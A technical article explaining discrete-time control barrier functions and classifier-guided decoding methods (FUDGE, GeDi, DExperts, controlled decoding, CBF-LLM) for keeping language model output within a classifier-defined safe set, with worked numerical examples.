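# Discrete-time control barrier functions for language model decoding

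## Decoding as a discrete-time control problem

A control barrier function is a tool from control engineering for keeping a system, such as a car or a walking robot, within states that its designers consider safe. It assigns each state a number, zero or more for safe states and negative for unsafe ones, and limits how fast that number may fall from one time step to the next. A system that starts in a safe state and obeys this limit provably stays safe. Since August 2024, when the first barrier filter on next-token probabilities appeared, several groups have applied the idea to language models. In this setting, the state is the text generated so far, and the number comes from a classifier's rating of that text.

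Training can make harmful output rarer, but it doesn't prove that the next answer will be harmless. Barrier functions are attractive because they come with a proof. However, the proof is about a number that the designer chose to compute, and its value for finished text depends on how well a text generator can be modelled as a controlled system.

### From logits to the next token

A language model works with tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, which in current models runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model takes in the text so far, prompt included (the prefix), and computes one number for every entry in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and a higher logit marks a more likely continuation. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

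P(t) = exp(z(t)/T) / Σₛ exp(z(s)/T)

Here z(t) is the logit of token t, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a positive number that the operator sets. Suppose the prefix is "The weather today is" and the vocabulary has three tokens, "lovely", "cold" and "awful", with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the probability of "lovely" to about 0.87, and raising T to 2 lowers it to about 0.51. Every token has a probability above zero at any temperature.

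Decoding means picking one token from this distribution. Greedy search takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Operators often trim the distribution before the draw, and *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual ways of doing so. Top-K sampling keeps only the K most probable tokens (with K = 2, "awful" drops out and the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27), while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The chosen token goes at the end of the text, the model runs again on the longer text, and the process repeats until a special end-of-text token is chosen.

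Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, write the loop as three equations, which combine into one:

x(k+1) = x(k) ⊕ C(G(x(k)))

Here k is the number of tokens generated so far, x(k) is the text at that point, G is the model together with softmax, C is the selection rule, and ⊕ appends a token to a text. Written this way, decoding is a discrete-time dynamical system because it has a state, x(k), and a rule that produces the next state each time k increases by one.

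Control theorists studied language models as control systems before anyone applied barrier functions to them. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) treated the prompt as the control input and asked which outputs it can produce. They found that for at least 97% of the Wikitext passages they tested, some prompt of at most ten tokens could make the model produce the correct next token. Barrier functions address the reverse problem of keeping the model from producing certain outputs.

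### Safe sets and a braking car

The standard account of barrier functions is Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, and one of their examples comes from adaptive cruise control. A car follows another at distance D and speed v. The engineers want a time gap of at least τ seconds between the two, so they define the barrier score

h = D − τv

The safe set contains every combination of distance and speed for which h is at least 0. The set is forward invariant if a car that starts in it never leaves, which is what "safe" means in this literature. The score h has to account for speed because a car five metres from a wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second still has a positive distance to the wall but cannot stop in time.

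In continuous time the barrier condition requires that at every state some available input u satisfies

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate at which the score changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the safe set, where h is large, the score may drop quickly. At the edge, where h = 0, it may not drop at all. The edge part is old: in the 1940s Nagumo proved that a set is invariant exactly when the score does not fall at its boundary (given some smoothness). What the modern version adds is a constraint on the whole interior, so that a controller starts to respond before the system arrives at the edge.

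A safety filter enforces the condition. Another controller, or a human driver, proposes an input, and the filter finds the closest input that satisfies the condition. Ames and colleagues write this as minimizing ½‖u − k(x)‖² subject to the barrier condition, where k(x) is the proposed input. If the proposal already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. This minimal intervention is a large part of what made the method attractive for text, where large changes tend to ruin the prose.

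### The condition in discrete time, and its proof

Text has no rates of change, only steps, so the discrete-time version is the one that matters here. Write h(k) for the score of the state at step k. The condition is

h(k+1) − h(k) ≥ −α h(k)

with α now a plain number between 0 and 1. In words, the score may lose at most a fraction α of its current value in one step. Moving h(k) to the other side and setting γ = 1 − α gives the more convenient form

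h(k+1) ≥ γ h(k)

where γ, the decay factor, is the fraction of the score that must survive each step.

Invariance follows from proving by induction that h(k) ≥ γᵏ h(0) at every step k. At k = 0, both sides are equal. If the inequality holds at step k, multiplying it by γ, which is nonnegative, gives γ h(k) ≥ γᵏ⁺¹ h(0). The barrier condition gives h(k+1) ≥ γ h(k), so h(k+1) ≥ γᵏ⁺¹ h(0), and the inequality holds at step k+1. If h(0) ≥ 0, then γᵏ h(0) is never negative, so the score h(k) is never negative either.

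For a system that starts at h(0) = 0.8 and loses as much as the rule permits at every step, the scores are:

| Step | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

At γ = 0 the rule forbids only negative scores, and at γ = 1 the score may never fall. In between, the floor moves with the score, so a rise in the score also raises the next floor. This makes the rule stricter than the table suggests. For example, with γ = 0.5, consider a run of scores 0.8, 0.5, 0.6, 0.2. The drop to 0.5 is allowed because the floor is 0.4, and the rise to 0.6 is also allowed. But that rise lifts the next floor to 0.3, so the step to 0.2 breaks the rule, even though 0.2 is a safe score and lies above the 0.1 in the table.

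The inequality in the proof also holds when h(0) is negative. If h starts at −0.8 and γ = 0.5, h must be at least −0.4 after one step and at least −0.2 after two, so the system approaches the safe set but is not guaranteed to enter it. At γ = 1, the inequality requires only that h not decrease.

The meanings of α and γ vary between the original papers. Miyaoka and Inoue use both letters as above, but some of the robotics papers use γ for the quantity called α here, and others use α for the quantity called γ here.

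### What the decay factor costs

The car from the earlier example now has a controller that sets a new speed every half second. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second, a stationary queue is 60 metres ahead, and τ is 2 seconds, so h = 60 − 2 × 20 = 20. During each half second, the car travels at the speed it already had. The driver wants to continue at 20 metres per second.

With γ = 0, the filter does not intervene for the first two steps, while the score falls from 20 to 10 to 0. On the third step it has to cut the speed to 15, a deceleration of 10 metres per second squared, which is about the most that tyres can deliver on a dry road. With γ = 0.5, the filter does not intervene on the first step. It then caps the speed at 17.5 and next at about 14.4, so the car never has to brake harder than 6.25 metres per second squared. With γ = 1, the filter caps the speed at 15 on the first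 step, which again requires a deceleration of 10 metres per second squared.

If the car has weaker brakes, with a maximum deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the filter with γ = 1 fails immediately because no speed the car can reach satisfies the condition. The filter with γ = 0 fails on the third step. Only the middle setting stops the car without breaking the rule. The condition is called feasible at a state if at least one available input satisfies it. The induction proof assumes feasibility at every step and does not apply when the condition is infeasible.

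Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020) describe one side of this trade-off in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*. From a given state, a larger decay factor (in the notation used here) leaves a smaller set of permitted next states, which can be so small that the system cannot reach any state in it. But as the car with γ = 0 shows, a lax rule that is easy to satisfy now can lead to a nominally safe state with no safe successor.

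In *Systematic Design of Discrete-time Control Barrier Functions using Maximal Output Admissible Sets*, Freire and Nicotra (2023) use the term "candidate" barrier function for a score that marks safe states correctly but doesn't guarantee that the system can stay in them. They note that using candidates is common and causes problems. In a simulation of an F-16's pitch control, they used six natural candidates, one for each limit on the angle of attack and the control surfaces. They could not find decay factors that kept the problem feasible until they switched to a gentler underlying controller, and even then they had no guarantee for other starting positions.

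One repair, from Ames and colleagues, is to choose a fallback manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and score each state by the worst value the safety measure would take along the path the manoeuvre would produce from there. A state then counts as safe if the fallback would get the system out of it unharmed. Most classifiers applied to text instead rate only the words already written.

### Where the discrete-time form came from

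*Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems* (Agrawal and Sreenath, 2017) introduced the discrete-time condition, extending barrier functions from continuous time so that a two-legged robot could walk among moving obstacles. The discrete-time filter can be harder to compute. In continuous time, the condition is linear in the input for the systems engineers usually consider, so the filter reduces to a quadratic program that a computer can solve very quickly. In discrete time, the filter has to evaluate the score at the next state. That score can depend on the input in any way, so the filter is in general a nonlinear program.

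Zeng and colleagues then built the condition into model predictive control, a method that plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and plans again. They argued that the usual constraint, keeping a minimum distance from the obstacle, has no effect until the obstacle comes within the planning horizon, so the robot reacts late. The barrier condition restrains the robot earlier. They demonstrated this with a simulated racing car that overtakes other cars. Miyaoka and Inoue cite this paper for the discrete-time condition in their text filter, which they use to control sentiment.

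Freire and Nicotra show that a set can be kept invariant if and only if, at every state in it, some input leads to a next state that is also in it. This result deserves more attention than it gets in the work on text. It is the condition with γ = 0, so a decay factor above zero adds nothing to the guarantee that the score stays non-negative. A positive factor does make the score fall more gradually, which for a car means gentler braking and fewer dead ends. Experiments are needed to determine whether text generation benefits in a comparable way.

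### Matching the parts to text

When decoding is treated as a control problem, the state is the prefix or, in some papers, the activations, which are the numbers the network's layers compute between the prefix and the logits. The barrier score comes from a classifier. If the classifier gives a text a 0.9 probability of being harmless and the designer sets the threshold at 0.5, the score is 0.4. Each decoding step is one time step, and the control input is whatever the filter may change during that step.

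Three interventions could serve as that input. A filter can change the logits or the next-token probabilities before sampling. It can let the model propose a token and then accept, reject or replace it. Or it can add a correction to the network's activations, which changes the logits.

"Closest to the proposed input" also needs a new definition. Ordinary distance still works for activations, which are vectors of real numbers. For probabilities, the usual measure is KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Single tokens have no natural distance between them, so a token can't be adjusted slightly the way braking can.

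Papers that apply control theory to neural networks differ in what they treat as a time step. In much of this literature, including the work of Rodríguez Abella and colleagues, each layer is a time step, with the layer's content as the state and the weights as the control input. In decoding, each token is a time step, which includes a complete pass through all the layers. A guarantee that holds across layers does not automatically hold across tokens, or vice versa.

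### Where the match is imperfect

A car's state is a short list of numbers whose length never changes. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) defines a language model's state as a token sequence and the state space as the set of all possible sequences, so the state gets longer with every step. The induction proof still holds because it uses only the scores h(0), h(1), h(2) and so on, not the states that produced them. However, the classifier need not give similar scores to two texts that differ by one word, and a single "not" can reverse a score. A driver who has come too close to the car in front can drop back, leaving no trace of the earlier closeness in the car's state. A bad sentence stays in the prefix unless the system deletes it, and later sentences can only change how the whole text reads. These differences raise a separate question about what properties a text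 score needs for the guarantee to be meaningful.

The inputs also differ, because they come from a finite vocabulary. The filter therefore doesn't have to solve the nonlinear program that troubled Agrawal and Sreenath. It can append each token in turn, run the classifier on the result and note which tokens pass. This takes one classifier run per candidate at every step, so practical filters check only the more probable tokens. A finite vocabulary also means that if the score is high and γ is close to 1, only a handful of odd tokens may satisfy the condition, or none.

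Then there is the dice roll. In the basic theory the input determines the next state. With sampling, a filter that sets probabilities does not determine the next token. Robotics has a counterpart in random disturbances, and the news from there is discouraging. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, studied robots subject to random pushes of unlimited size, for which no controller can promise invariance. Given enough time, such a robot leaves any bounded safe set with probability 1. What remains is a bound on the probability of leaving within a given number of steps. If the barrier condition holds on average, and not necessarily for every outcome, their theorem in its simplest case says that the probability of leaving the safe set within n steps is at most

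1 − (h(0)/M) γⁿ

where M is the highest value the score can take. Put in numbers that a text filter might have: h(0) = 0.8, M = 1, γ = 0.9, and a continuation of 30 tokens. The bound comes to 97%. With γ = 0.99 it is 41% for 30 tokens and over 99% for an answer of 500. The true probability may be far lower, but as a guarantee this is close to worthless.

Text does have one advantage over the robot, in that the possible outcomes of the draw form a finite list known before the draw. A filter that sets the probability of every failing token to zero restores the exact guarantee, because the condition then holds whichever token is drawn. Selecting the token directly has the same effect, provided that the filter checks the token before appending it. Correcting the activations is not enough on its own, because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so failing tokens can still be drawn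 unless a further step removes them.

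## Classifier-guided decoding before barrier functions, up to 2024

The simplest way to keep unwanted words out of a text is a blocklist, a list of forbidden words written by the operator. At each step, the decoder sets the probability of any token that would complete a forbidden word to zero, then renormalizes the remaining probabilities by dividing them by their sum. This is usually called masking. A blocklist needs no classifier, and it guarantees that the listed words never appear.

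The guarantee covers only the listed words, however. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, point out that a hard rule works for properties that the decoder can check one word at a time. Hafez, an earlier poetry generator, enforced metre and rhyme this way by never choosing a word that broke them. Topic, formality and harm can't be checked one word at a time. For example, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, give the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The next word "her" leads towards a description of violence, while "his" might begin "his coat". An operator can't put "her" on a blocklist, so a filter for harm has to estimate how the sentence will continue.

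### Predicting the finished text from a prefix

Yang and Klein train a classifier to estimate P(a | x), the probability that a text beginning with x will have attribute a, such as formality, once it is finished. The training data are finished texts labelled for the attribute, and the prefix ending at each token gets the same label as the whole text. The opening "I would" from a formal letter is therefore labelled formal, even though nothing in it is formal yet.

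Bayes' rule then turns the language model's probabilities into probabilities for text with the attribute:

P(t | x, a) = P(a | x ⊕ t) · P(t | x) / P(a | x)

The denominator is the same for every token t, so the decoder can ignore it. The decoder multiplies each token's original probability by the classifier's output for the prefix extended with that token, then renormalizes. For the earlier prefix "The weather today is", the original probabilities of "lovely", "cold" and "awful" were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the classifier gives the three extended prefixes a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of becoming cheerful text, the new probabilities are 0.82, 0.17 and 0.01.

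Because the classifier makes predictions about the finished text, it can favour words that set up later ones. In one poetry test, the model had to rhyme with "fear" after exactly ten syllables. It could have written "clear" after seven, but it wrote "pretty" first so that "clear" was the tenth syllable. In topic-control tests, Yang and Klein compared FUDGE with a decoder that added a bonus to every word on a topic list. That decoder tended to repeat words from the list, and its texts contained fewer other topic-related words than the unmodified model's did. Human raters judged 78% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, against 16% for the unmodified model.

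On couplets, where a program checked metre, rhyme and sentence ending, FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time and the unmodified model never did. Yang and Klein say their method cannot fully guarantee the attribute, because the classifier is only approximate and because, to save time, they run it on the 200 most probable tokens and ignore the rest. A classifier of this kind also never outputs exactly zero, so a bad token among the 200 always has some chance of being selected.

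Running the classifier on every candidate is slow, and two methods avoided it. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) uses a small language model that can write in either a desired or an undesired style. It runs this model once in each style and compares the two sets of next-token probabilities to rate the whole vocabulary. It also masks some low-rated tokens, but always keeps enough tokens to hold a set share of the probability, however low their ratings. DExperts adds to each token's logit the logit from a model trained on harmless comments, and subtracts the logit from one trained on toxic comments. With this correction, the chance that an automatic classifier rated at least one of 25 GPT-2 continuations as toxic fell from 52% to 13%.

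### The value function and how to learn it

In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe the prediction problem in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions that earn reward. A reward r rates the finished text, and unfinished text earns nothing. The value V(x) of a prefix x is the average reward the model would earn if it continued from x many times. If r is 1 for safe text and 0 for unsafe text, V(x) is the probability that the finished text will be safe. For example, if 70 of 100 continuations of a prefix are safe, its value is about 0.7.

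The value depends on the model as well as the prefix, since a more careful model would finish the same opening safely more often. It also satisfies a consistency rule. For unfinished text,

V(x) = Σₜ P(t | x) V(x ⊕ t)

and for finished text V(x) = r(x). In words, the value now is the average of the values one token later. If the cheerful-text probabilities in the weather example are exact values, the prefix itself has a value of 0.67 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0.1, or about 0.73. Choosing "lovely" raises it to 0.9 and choosing "awful" drops it to 0.1. Under ordinary sampling, the rises and falls cancel on average.

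Running hundreds of continuations at every decoding step takes too much compute, so Mudgal and colleagues train a second network, the prefix scorer, to estimate V. They try two training methods. CD-FUDGE follows Yang and Klein. The model writes a complete text, and the scorer learns to predict that text's reward from each of its prefixes. Each reward is a noisy label, because a prefix with value 0.7 will sometimes be labeled 1 and sometimes 0. But minimizing squared error pulls the estimate towards the average label, which is the value. CD-Q uses the consistency rule instead. It moves the estimate for x towards the weighted average of the scorer's current estimates one token later, and uses the actual reward only at the end of the text. This allows training on texts that the model did not write.

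The resulting scorers were only moderately accurate at judging harm. On pairs of finished responses that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, both scorers rated the preferred response higher about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied their training signal and 50% for guessing. Because the responses were finished, the scorers did not have to predict how they would continue, so part of the error did not come from prediction. Mudgal and colleagues suspect noisy training data.

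### Why the reweighting is exponential

Given a score s(t) = V(x ⊕ t) for each candidate token, the decoder still needs a rule for how far to shift the probabilities. Always taking the highest score would soon ruin the prose. Mudgal and colleagues choose the distribution Q that maximizes expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the model's own distribution P:

λ Σₜ Q(t) s(t) − KL(Q ‖ P)

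The penalty is the KL divergence, Σₜ Q(t) ln(Q(t)/P(t)), and λ, which is zero or more, sets how much the score counts against it. The solution takes a few lines. Putting both terms under one sum gives

Σₜ Q(t) [λ s(t) − ln(Q(t)/P(t))] = Σₜ Q(t) ln( P(t) exp(λ s(t)) / Q(t) )

The numerator inside the logarithm is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to 1. Call its sum Z = Σₜ P(t) exp(λ s(t)), and define Q*(t) = P(t) exp(λ s(t)) / Z, which does. Substituting Z · Q*(t) for the numerator turns the objective into

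ln Z − KL(Q ‖ Q*)

Z doesn't depend on Q, so the objective is largest when the KL divergence is zero. That happens only when Q = Q*, which gives the rule

Q(t) ∝ P(t) exp(λ · s(t))

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be renormalized. For the weather example, the results are:

| Token | Value | Original | FUDGE | λ = 2 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lovely | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.993 |
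| cold | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| awful | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00005 |

The earlier methods turn out to be the same rule with other scores. If s(t) is the logarithm of the classifier's probability and λ is 1, the exponential undoes the logarithm and the rule is FUDGE's. GeDi's main step uses the same kind of score with λ above 1. In DExperts, the score is the difference between the two logits. All of them are forms of reweighting, which raises or lowers probabilities smoothly and excludes nothing by itself. At λ = 10, "awful" still comes up about once in 22,000 draws. (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, later replaced the exponential with a hard threshold on the value.)

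How well token-by-token reweighting works depends on the attribute. It achieved more reward for the same KL divergence than DPO and IPO, two methods that retrain the model, when the reward was response length. It gave little improvement over them when the reward was helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Choosing whole blocks

Mudgal and colleagues got better results on helpfulness and harmlessness by scoring after each block of tokens rather than after each token. Their blockwise best-of-K procedure samples K continuations of M tokens each from the unmodified model, scores the K extended prefixes and keeps the block with the highest score. It repeats this until a chosen block ends the text. If M is the length of the whole response, the procedure is ordinary best-of-K, which keeps the best of K complete answers. With shorter blocks, a user sees the first words after M tokens rather than after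 K full answers.

Blockwise methods can also need fewer samples. In the length experiment, blockwise selection with K = 6 matched ordinary best-of-K with K = 50 in reward and KL divergence. For helpfulness and harmlessness, it clearly improved on the base model but did not match ordinary best-of-K at equal KL divergence, and smaller blocks generally made the trade-off worse. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an apparently conflicting result on 1,024 prompts from a similar dataset, where blockwise methods with 16-token blocks and K = 4 earned higher worst-case rewards than ordinary best-of-16.

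The two findings are compatible because the experiments hold different things fixed. An upper bound that Mudgal and colleagues use for the KL divergence of blockwise selection is

(ln K − (K − 1)/K) × number of blocks

With K = 4, the first factor is about 0.64. The KL divergence from the original model is then at most 0.64 when choosing once among complete 256-token answers, but may be as high as 10.2 when choosing sixteen times among 16-token blocks. Mudgal and colleagues compare methods only at divergences below 10, because above that the text shows clear signs of exploiting the reward. Short blocks yield more reward per sample, but they may move the output much further from the original model.

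Separate scorers have the practical advantage that they can be reused with other models. A CD-Q scorer trained with the smallest PaLM 2 model, Google's language model at the time, worked about as well as best-of-K on two larger versions without retraining, even though, strictly speaking, each model has its own value function.

However, blockwise selection appends the least bad candidate block even when every candidate would make the text unsafe. If half of the possible blocks are unsafe, four independent draws will all be unsafe one time in sixteen. For this reason, Miyaoka and Inoue later used blockwise selection as a baseline for their barrier filter.

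### Control theory without a controller

While this work treated decoding as prediction or reinforcement learning, two papers from 2023 described language models in terms of control theory. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) model a chatbot as a random dynamical system and ask which meanings a user can steer it to, where a meaning is a set of equivalent sentences. They argue that a well-trained model can reach any meaning, even if only with small probability, so a skilled adversary could steer it anywhere. They add that a designer could shape the sampling to keep the model from entering undesirable regions. They compare this approach, which is very close to a barrier function, to obstacle avoidance in robots.

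Bhargava and colleagues also found that prompts of at most four tokens could turn some of the least likely next tokens into the most likely ones. This matters for reweighting because a token that is safe only because its probability is low under one prompt may be the most likely token under another. Miyaoka and Inoue credit both papers with theoretical analysis but say that neither developed a method for designing a controller.

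### Preferring high scores and forbidding falls

In the weather example, suppose a barrier filter's score is the value minus a threshold of 0.5. The prefix scores 0.23, and the three tokens lead to scores of 0.4, 0 and −0.4. With γ = 0, the filter removes "awful" and leaves "lovely" and "cold" at 0.73 and 0.27, in the same ratio as before. With γ = 0.5, the next score must be at least about 0.12, so the filter also removes "cold". By contrast, reweighting at λ = 2 keeps all three tokens but shifts probability from "cold" to "lovely", although both meet the threshold.

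Miyaoka and Inoue describe their filter as new because it responds to the change in the score, while earlier methods respond to the score itself. That distinction alone makes no difference for exponential reweighting, because subtracting the current score from every s(t) multiplies every token's weight by the same factor, which renormalizing removes. The current score matters only when it sets a cut-off. With γ = 0.5, the rule forbids a token that lowers the score from 0.23 to 0, but would allow the same token if the prefix already scored 0.

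At γ = 0, the filter is in effect a blocklist that a classifier recomputes for every prefix. Miyaoka and Inoue say that γ = 1 is equivalent to a blocklist, but this is inconsistent with their inequality. Reweighting always leaves a distribution to sample from, so unlike a barrier filter, it never becomes infeasible.

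## August 2024: a barrier filter on next-token probabilities

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), of Keio University in Japan, introduced the first barrier filter for text in *CBF-LLM*. They wanted to keep a model's output positive in tone while changing as little of it as possible. They looked for an intervention that was weaker than halting generation when the text turns undesirable, and whose strength the operator could adjust. They ruled out halting because it discards the model's abilities.

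Miyaoka and Inoue's filter masks the next-token probabilities before the sampler draws a token. It doesn't change the language model's weights, and an operator can attach it to any model that exposes its full list of next-token probabilities. The researchers call the framework "learning-free", which is true of the language model, but the barrier score comes from a second model trained on labelled text.

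### A score from a tweet classifier

Miyaoka and Inoue call the barrier score a "language-constraint function" and expect its size to indicate how desirable or undesirable the text is. Any classifier that outputs a graded score, not just a label, can supply it, and replacing the classifier changes what the filter enforces.

For their experiment they used a version of RoBERTa, a type of language model that people mostly use to label text, not to write it. Its model card, Hugging Face's *Twitter-roBERTa-base for Sentiment Analysis* (2022), gives the training data as about 124 million tweets from January 2018 to December 2021, followed by further training on a sentiment benchmark. The classifier gives every text a negative, a neutral and a positive score, which add up to 1. The barrier score is

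h(x) = s(positive) − max(s(negative), s(neutral))

A text with scores of 0.7 for positive, 0.2 for neutral and 0.1 for negative has h = 0.5. The value of h lies between −1 and 1, and it is zero when the positive score equals the higher of the other two scores. The edge of the safe set is therefore where the classifier's highest-scoring label changes.

The formula gives some odd results near that edge. Positive, neutral and negative scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give h = 0.1, so the text counts as safe even though the classifier puts 60% of its weight on the other two labels. Scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.05 give h = −0.05, so that text counts as unsafe even though its positive score is higher.

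Neutral text is outside the safe set. A bus timetable would probably be excluded, and so would much ordinary factual prose. The classifier rates an example from the model card, "Covid cases are increasing fast!", as 0.72 negative. For this sentence, h is between −0.72 and −0.45, depending on how the remaining 0.28 is divided between the other labels.

### Checking tokens in order of probability

With P′(t) for a token's probability after masking and before renormalizing, the filter's rule is:

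P′(t) = P(t) if h(x ⊕ t) − h(x) ≥ −α h(x), and P′(t) = 0 otherwise

With γ = 1 − α, this is the familiar rule h(x ⊕ t) ≥ γ h(x). The formula displayed in the 2024 paper has ≤ instead of ≥, so implementing it literally would remove the tokens that pass and keep the ones that fail. This is a misprint, because the paper's pseudocode and the formula in Miyaoka and Inoue's 2025 paper both have the correct direction.

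The pseudocode generates one token as follows:

1. Run the language model on the prefix x and sort the vocabulary from the most to the least probable token.
2. Append the most probable token not yet checked to x, and run the classifier on the result.
3. If the new score is at least γ h(x), keep the token with its original probability. Otherwise leave its probability at zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until K tokens have passed.
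5. Divide the K surviving probabilities by their sum, draw one token and append it to x.

Step 4 differs from ordinary top-K sampling. If the filter first took the K most probable tokens and then removed the failures, it might have only two or three tokens left, or none. Instead it keeps going down the list. When 20 of the 50 most probable tokens fail, the sampler still has 30 to choose from, some of which ordinary top-30 sampling would never have considered. These late additions have low probabilities, and renormalizing preserves the ratios between the survivors, so the sampler seldom picks them unless most of the likelier tokens have failed. (In 2025, Miyaoka and Inoue proved that this kind of masking is the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that satisfies the condition.)

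The procedure assumes that at least K tokens pass. If fewer do, the loop in the pseudocode runs past the end of the list, and the pseudocode doesn't specify what to do next. An implementer has to add a fallback, such as sampling from the tokens that did pass, but no fallback preserves the guarantee if no tokens pass.

Each step takes at least K classifier runs, plus one for every rejected token. With K = 30, a 30-token continuation needs at least 900 classifier runs, compared with 30 runs of the language model.

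### Five candidate tokens

Suppose the current prefix scores 0.5 and the vocabulary has only five tokens. If the filter checks all of them, the new probabilities are:

| Token | Original probability | Score after appending | γ = 0 | γ = 0.4 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.444 | 0.571 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.278 | 0.357 | 0 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.222 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
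| E | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.056 | 0.071 | 1 |

With γ = 0, the next score must be at least 0, so only D fails. The other four probabilities add up to 0.90, and dividing each by 0.90 gives the new values. With γ = 0.4, the minimum score is 0.2, which also removes C, although C would have kept the text inside the safe set. With γ = 1, the minimum is 0.5, and even A fails because it lowers the score by 0.05. The model must then choose E, which had a probability of 0.05 before filtering.

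The average next score is 0.285 without a filter. It rises to 0.34 with γ = 0, 0.41 with γ = 0.4 and 0.60 with γ = 1. At γ = 0.4, the misprinted formula would have kept C and D with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, giving an average score of zero.

The number of rejected tokens depends on K, the number of tokens the filter must accept, as well as on how strict the rule is. With γ = 0.4 and K = 2, the filter accepts A and B and stops without checking C, D or E, so it records no rejections. With K = 3, it rejects C and D before accepting E, so it records two.

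The order of strictness reverses when the prefix has a negative score. If the prefix scored −0.5, the three floors would be 0, −0.2 and −0.5. The filter with γ = 0 would still remove D, while the other two would allow all five tokens. Miyaoka and Inoue describe α = 0, which is γ = 1, as the strictest setting, but this is true only while the text is inside the safe set.

### One prompt and a hundred samples

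Miyaoka and Inoue tested the filter on Llama 3 8B, an openly available model from Meta with eight billion parameters. They used a single prompt, "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but". The final "but" steers the model towards a discouraging remark, so a positivity filter has negative text to correct. The temperature was 1, K was 30, and each continuation was limited to 30 new tokens. They generated 100 samples but didn't specify whether this was the total or the number for each setting.

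The experiment compared no filter, a blocklist, and the barrier filter at two strengths. The blocklist is the barrier filter with the same classifier and γ = 0, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the decay factor.

| Setting | α | γ | Mean rejected tokens per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 0 |
| Blocklist | 1 | 0 | 209.79 |
| Barrier filter, mild | 0.8 | 0.2 | 137.90 |
| Barrier filter, strict | 0.3 | 0.7 | 161.59 |

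Without a filter, the model tended to continue in the direction the prompt set. One continuation began "you are not so much. Why?" and another described the reader's research as still in its infancy. With the strict filter, one sample included "you are already such a good one now".

Miyaoka and Inoue report that all the filtered texts were positive. This adds little to the proof, because the filter accepts only tokens that the classifier rates as positive in context, and the same classifier judges the filtered texts. A human reader might well disagree with some of its ratings. One blocklist sample ends "The world is too great and your work is too tiny." A sample from the mild barrier filter includes the claim that nobody can be happy while working all day.

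Masking can also damage the writing. One blocklist sample starts with "I donot belie...", breaks off and begins a new line. An unfiltered sample has "I do not believe" in the same place. The filter may have blocked the normal wording and left the model with a misspelling that the classifier didn't recognize as negative, but one sample isn't enough to confirm this.

The main result is that the mild barrier filter rejected 34% fewer tokens than the blocklist, and the strict one 23% fewer. Miyaoka and Inoue conclude that a barrier filter can achieve the same goal with fewer interventions.

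The mild filter saves little computation, however. Assuming every text ran to the full 30 tokens, the blocklist rejected about 7 tokens per step before finding 30 acceptable ones, and the mild filter rejected between 4 and 5, so the mild filter needs only 6% fewer classifier runs.

A rejection count is also a rough measure of how much the filter changes the text. Rejecting a token with a probability of 0.4 counts the same as rejecting one with a probability of 0.0001, though the first has a large effect on the text and the second almost none. The total probability removed at each step would have been more informative. The averages are reported without any measure of spread, so it is hard to know whether the gap between the mild and the strict filter would recur in another run. In the later test on 50 prompts, the count did not rise or fall steadily with γ.

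### Why a stricter filter can reject fewer tokens

At any one prefix with a score of zero or more, a stricter rule rejects every token that a laxer rule rejects, and possibly others. So if the stricter barrier filters rejected fewer tokens over a whole text, they can only have done so by leading the model to different prefixes.

Near the edge of the safe set, the rules hardly differ. At a score of 0.05, the next score must be at least 0 under the blocklist, 0.01 under the mild filter and 0.035 under the strict one, and a slightly discouraging word could violate any of them. At a score of 0.6, the floors are 0, 0.12 and 0.42, so the choice of rule matters much more. The blocklist allows the score to drop from 0.6 to almost 0 in one step, and in the experiment it often selected tokens that left the score near 0.

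A hypothetical example shows how this can produce the observed order. Suppose a text is either warm, with a score of 0.6, or lukewarm, with a score of 0.1, and tends to stay that way. In a warm text, for every 30 tokens that keep the score at 0.6, another one would turn the text lukewarm and another two would cause a brief, harmless dip to 0.4. In a lukewarm text, for every 30 tokens that pass the filter, another ten would make the score negative.

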